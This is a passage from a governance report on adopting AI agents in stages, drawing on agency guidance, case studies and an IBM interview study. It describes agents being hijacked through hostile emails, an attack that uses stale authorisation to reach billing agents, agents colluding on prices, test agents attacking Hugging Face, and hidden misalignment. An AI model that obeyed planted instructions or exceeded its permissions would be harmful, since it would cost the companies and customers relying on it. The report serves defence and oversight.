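Frameworks also disagree on where to put systems of many agents. AWS includes them in full agency, and Zhang and colleagues made collective autonomy their highest level. IMDA treats the number of agents as a separate source of complexity, which is more accurate because a team of agents could work under strict approval. This report puts systems of many agents in the last stage because their defences are the least mature, but a company could connect several agents long before it gives any of them much freedom.

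A company can also be at several stages at once. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business automation company, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos first scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

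Dayos classes password resets and access requests as fully reversible, and a reviewer audits only a sample of them afterwards. But an attacker who obtains a new password may copy files before the audit, and cancelling the password won't get the files back. A company should ask whether it can reverse the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

### The agencies' advice to start small

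In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners first ask whether a company needs an agent at all, since simplifying or abolishing a repetitive process may be safer. If the company goes ahead, they advise starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, extending access and autonomy in phases, and withdrawing them if evaluations show failures.

Taken literally, the agencies' limit to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would keep most companies in the first two stages, because even an agent that only looks up parcels can see customers' names and addresses. But the agencies also explain how to control high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further. A company that goes further should record why the benefit justifies the extra risk and who accepted that risk.

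The agencies prefer reversibility to efficiency, which can mean slower service. Suppose an agent can pay refunds immediately or hold them until the next morning. Customers would prefer immediate refunds, but holding them gives staff a chance to cancel a batch of false ones. The delay is usually worth the complaints until the company knows how often the agent makes mistakes and how well it resists attacks.

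Britain's NCSC offers a test for whether to deploy an agent at all. If an organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" an agent's actions, the agent is not ready, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Because the test refers to actions, a workable reading is that staff can state in advance what the agent may do and reconstruct afterwards what it did. Requiring a full explanation of why the language model produced a particular output would rule out every agent, since nobody can give one. To check containment, staff can revoke the agent's access in a drill and time how long it takes to stop.

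The NCSC also wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. A company may assign all five roles and still be unable to stop an agent that runs overnight, because the person who can stop it is asleep.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models. The NCSC advises companies to assess how much autonomy a system needs. DIGIT explains that the NCSC distinguishes between having people approve actions beforehand, having people watch and be able to intervene, and letting systems run with no human review. The choice should depend on the consequences of unexpected behaviour. In the four stages, people approve actions during a pilot and supervised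 work, and watch for problems once they delegate. Letting a system work without review makes sense only where the worst possible loss is trivial.

### What each stage requires

During a pilot, the first risks are unneeded access and faulty drafts. Hostile text can already reach the model, but it can do little harm if the agent has no way to send or change anything. The agencies' prerequisites include strong authentication, credentials that expire when a job ends, and a tested plan for incidents. The company also needs complete logs and a measured error rate before it moves beyond the pilot. It should suspend the pilot if the agent gains access that nobody approved, because this means the company is wrong about what the agent can do.

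In October 2025, GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, began a pilot that gave two coding assistants to its own developers. They could use the assistants only on low-risk systems and could not connect them to outside tools. During the pilot, GovTech prepared for wider use by building central logging and a controlled route to approved tools, and by having testers attack these safeguards. It then began extending the assistants to developers at other government agencies, with contractors to follow. IMDA suggests limiting a rollout in the same three ways, by restricting who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach.

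Once the agent can make approved changes, the main new danger is that reviewers will approve requests without checking them. The agencies advise that people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change a request and how long they take. A low rejection rate could mean that reviewers have stopped reading the requests or that the agent makes few bad ones. The company can find out which by planting a few requests it knows to be bad, as Anthropic did in its study of developers.

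Approval can become more useful if the reviewer gets better information. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language. It can also ask for approval again when a command resembles one the user has already allowed but is riskier.

Before delegating work to an agent, a company has to replace the human reviewer with limits that ordinary software enforces, a way to undo mistakes, and live monitoring. It can test the limits on requests that reviewers rejected. If the software would have allowed one of them, the company still depends on people to catch that kind of request. If reviewers miss requests planted to test them, the company should let the agent only write drafts for that task until it has fixed the review, and then return to approvals.

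In delegated work, a hijacked or reckless agent can do damage before anyone sees its request. AWS recommends clear boundaries for each task, real-time monitoring, automatic kill switches and a record of normal behaviour for comparison. It also points out that people approve fewer actions but have to audit the agent and maintain more complex controls, so their work changes more than it shrinks. A company that counts only the approvals it no longer needs will overestimate its savings.

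The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its AI agent projects into five levels of agency. Projects at the lowest levels go through a quick review, while higher ones need an impact assessment or a review of the whole system's design. MSD is building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and won't allow projects at the highest levels until that software is in place. By default, it also confines each supplier's agents to that supplier's own software, because their behavior across several companies' products may be untested.

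Before connecting agents, a company needs a central register with a separate identity for each agent, limits on the rights one agent can pass to another, and a way to keep outside data separate from instructions. It should withdraw an agent's delegated powers if the agent exceeds its limits or monitoring stops working.

With many agents, testing each one alone is no longer enough. IMDA warns that agents may interpret the same request differently or pursue conflicting goals. Competitors' pricing agents might also settle on high prices without being told to collude. The agencies suggest having several agents approve moderately important actions and adding a person for the most serious ones. The benefit depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. If three reviewing agents each miss 10% of bad requests, all three will miss only 0.1% if their errors are independent, but may miss the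 full 10% if they run on the same model and share a blind spot.

Even a company used to agents may need tighter limits when they deal with outsiders. Stability Solutions, which builds systems for verifying data, runs 26 agents with wide access to its internal information. When it built its first agent for the public, it gave that agent a separate, selected set of data and had employees check outsiders' messages before the agent received them. The company should disconnect an agent from the others as soon as it acts on an outsider's instruction, and keep it disconnected until staff have traced the message's path.

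### A customer-service agent at each stage

The mailbox company can apply these stages to its own agent. The limits and volumes in this example are invented.

| Stage | The agent's work | Risks to address first | Needed before the next stage | Step back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded pilot | Drafts answers about parcels, which staff send | Unneeded access, faulty drafts | Access to orders only, full logs, a tested way to stop the agent | It can open unrelated records |
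| Supervised work | Sends replies and issues refunds after approval | Careless approval, hostile emails | Refund limits, delayed payment, live alerts, a low measured error rate | Staff approve planted bad requests |
| Delegated work | Answers routine emails and refunds up to £30 alone | Hijacking, overstepping, poisoned notes | A separate identity for each agent, checks on every request, separation of data and instructions | Refunds follow an unusual pattern |
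| Many agents | Deals with a billing agent and a courier's agent | Hostile messages, conflicting goals, shared faults | Not applicable | An agent obeys an outsider's instruction |

Suppose the company handles 40 refunds a day and wants to be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 1,000 is seriously wrong before it stops requiring approval. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 refunds without a serious error would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Such a record would therefore be good evidence that the rate is lower, but it would take 75 days to collect. A two-week trial of 400 to 600 refunds would be too short to support that claim.

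This calculation assumes that future refunds will resemble these and that reviewers would notice the errors. It also covers only mistakes that aren't caused by an attacker. The agent may not have been attacked during those 75 days, so the company still has to commission separate attack tests.

The business then grows to 2,000 messages a day. At one minute each, approving every reply would take more than 33 hours of staff time a day. The company lets the agent handle routine replies and refunds of up to £30 without approval, but staff still approve changes of address, because the company can't recover a parcel once a thief has collected it.

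The 400 daily refunds average £20 and total £8,000, so the finance system caps refunds at £10,000 a day and holds each one until the next morning. If someone hijacks the agent, the cap limits the day's payments, and the hold lets staff cancel the fraudulent refunds they catch in time. A patient attacker could still take about £2,000 a day without reaching the cap, so the company also looks for patterns such as repeated refunds to one account.

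When the company adds a billing agent and an outside scheduling tool, it could face an attack that the agencies describe. In this attack, a support agent checks its permissions only at startup, so an attacker who compromises the scheduling tool can use the agent's old authorisation to reach account management functions. Because the company hasn't properly separated its agents, the attacker can then move on to the ones that handle billing and refunds. Checking permission for each request would keep the attacker out of the account management functions, and isolating the agents from one another would make it much harder to reach the billing and refund agents.

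The agents might also fail without an attacker. In an example from IMDA, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each does its job, but the customer doesn't receive the promised refund. The company can avoid this by having the support agent check the refund rules in the finance system before it makes an offer.

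### How to step back

AWS calls for "graceful degradation", in which a system automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security alert. The system might require more approvals, remove some tools or switch the agent off. The agencies also recommend rules that automatically restrict permissions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. These restrictions should be automatic because an agent can act faster than people can respond, but a person should decide when to restore the agent's autonomy.

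A company may also need to reconsider the stage even if nothing has gone wrong. IMDA recommends a review after changes to the model, the tools, the business or the law, and a full governance review after a model update or a change in autonomy. The mailbox company's 3,000 refunds without a problem are much weaker evidence once a supplier replaces the model that handled them.

Attackers can exploit automatic restrictions to disable an agent. If a suspicious email is enough to switch off the agent, a competitor could shut it down every day by sending one. The mailbox company could instead isolate the suspect message and suspend refunds while the agent continues to answer simple questions from other customers.

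Returning to approvals also requires people who can do the work. IMDA warns that employees may lose basic skills as agents take over their tasks. If the mailbox company, which now receives 2,000 messages a day, had cut its support team to two people, it could no longer spend 33 staff hours a day on approvals. It should keep enough trained staff for urgent cases, practise working without the agent and let the other messages wait.

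### How developers set priorities in practice

Companies don't necessarily rank risks this way. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on the risks of agents for end users. Each developer filled in a questionnaire that identified relevant risks, then ranked five of them and explained the order in an interview of about an hour. The developers also drew a "bow-tie" diagram for one risk they had tried to reduce, with the risk in the middle, its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and controls for each.

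The developers mostly judged risks by their effect on the product's success. Fourteen considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task, 13 considered whether it would put off users, and 12 considered how badly the product might fail in use. Eleven considered the law, and nine considered clients' concerns or business goals. Developers paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses and lost user privacy.

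They also tended to give a risk higher priority when they didn't know how to mitigate it, and lower priority when the fix looked easy. This makes sense for allocating research time, but teams should often schedule easy fixes first, because a fix like removing an unneeded permission can be done in an afternoon. Otherwise, a company may put its best engineers on a hard problem while an old password stays in use.

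Developers often reduced risk by making their products less agentic. Fifteen developers restricted how far the agent could adapt, for instance by fixing its steps or the form of its answers. Eight limited its tools or environment, seven added human involvement, and five gave it simpler goals. One developer replaced a keyword search with an agent that could handle more varied requests, then turned the agent into a predefined workflow because its behaviour was hard to reproduce.

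These teams moved back one stage in adoption. That can be a sound decision, but the product loses some of the flexibility that justified using an agent. Twelve developers described a trade-off between safety and performance, and 22 mentioned the engineering effort that controls require. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because they also relied on language models. More mature deterministic controls could let companies keep more of an agent's usefulness at the same level of risk.

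These numbers count how many participants raised a subject, not how common it is among developers in general. All the participants worked for one company and already had experience with such risks, so Lee and colleagues may have found more awareness than exists elsewhere. They relied on what developers reported and did not measure whether the controls worked. The study is therefore better evidence of how teams reason about priorities than of which risks should come first.

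### Why frontier developers start with late-stage risks

A company that buys its models usually faces risks roughly in the order of the four stages. The developer of a frontier model can face last-stage risks before the model has any customers, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Developers therefore have to start by isolating training and tests, monitoring in real time, and researching misaligned aims. They can't wait to see what permissions the product will have before assessing the risk, because a model under test may have tools and freedom that no customer would get. The agencies advise developers to evaluate agents at different levels of autonomy, both with and without other agents present. This means testing multiple agents together before release, even if the first customers will use only one.

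Some advice for the last stage is of little use to ordinary customers. AWS's recommendations for full agency include "reward modeling", which shapes the behaviour that training rewards. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't do this, but it can limit the model's access, test its own agent and ask the supplier for evidence of how the model behaves in groups of agents.

The mailbox company should therefore put most of its effort into permissions, refund limits and recovery. But a company that further trains a model it has bought, or runs hundreds of coding agents internally, also takes on some of the developer's risks. And a good test result from the developer doesn't show that the customer has set up its own tools safely.

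### Whether stages encourage neglect of distant risks

A list of stages can give people an excuse to postpone difficult work. One developer in *The Perils of Agency* gave low priority to the risk that an agent would exploit users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map". If the agent had gained users before the team returned to the problem, the risk would already have been present while the roadmap still showed it as a later concern.

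An agent should therefore gain access in stages, but research on the defences for each stage should begin before the agent reaches it. The mailbox company needs to design its refund limits while the agent is still working under supervision, just as GovTech built its second-phase controls during the first phase. If a defence will take longer to develop than the current stage will last, work on it has to start even earlier.

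The objection is stronger for risks that depend on the model's capability, because a supplier might release a much more capable model while the company is still running a pilot. The company therefore needs capability triggers as well as adoption stages. Staging also leaves hidden misalignment unsolved and only limits how much a company entrusts to a model before anyone can test for it.

### Whether competition makes firms skip stages

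A careful company may lose customers to a rival that gives its agent full access on the first day. In the interviews with IBM developers, ten described risk work as competing with other business priorities and nine mentioned a lack of time, which suggests that this pressure is real. The agencies' guidance is voluntary, so it can't stop a rival from taking the risk, and the rival may go years without a serious incident.

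A company can still move through the stages quickly for some tasks. Dayos automated most of its IT requests quickly because it excluded the dangerous ones. The mailbox company can delegate questions about parcels within weeks and spend months on refunds. Skipping stages is also less useful if the company later has to rebuild its permissions after an accident, though this won't matter to a manager who expects to leave before then.

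Customers and regulators can change developers' incentives more reliably. The IBM developers gave more weight to risks that clients or the law cared about. AWS suggests using its scopes in procurement, and a large customer could require proof that a supplier's agent has passed an attack test before it gains access to personal data. A rival that skipped the test would lose the contract. Such a requirement would restrain frontier developers less, because their most dangerous work may happen before they have a product to sell.
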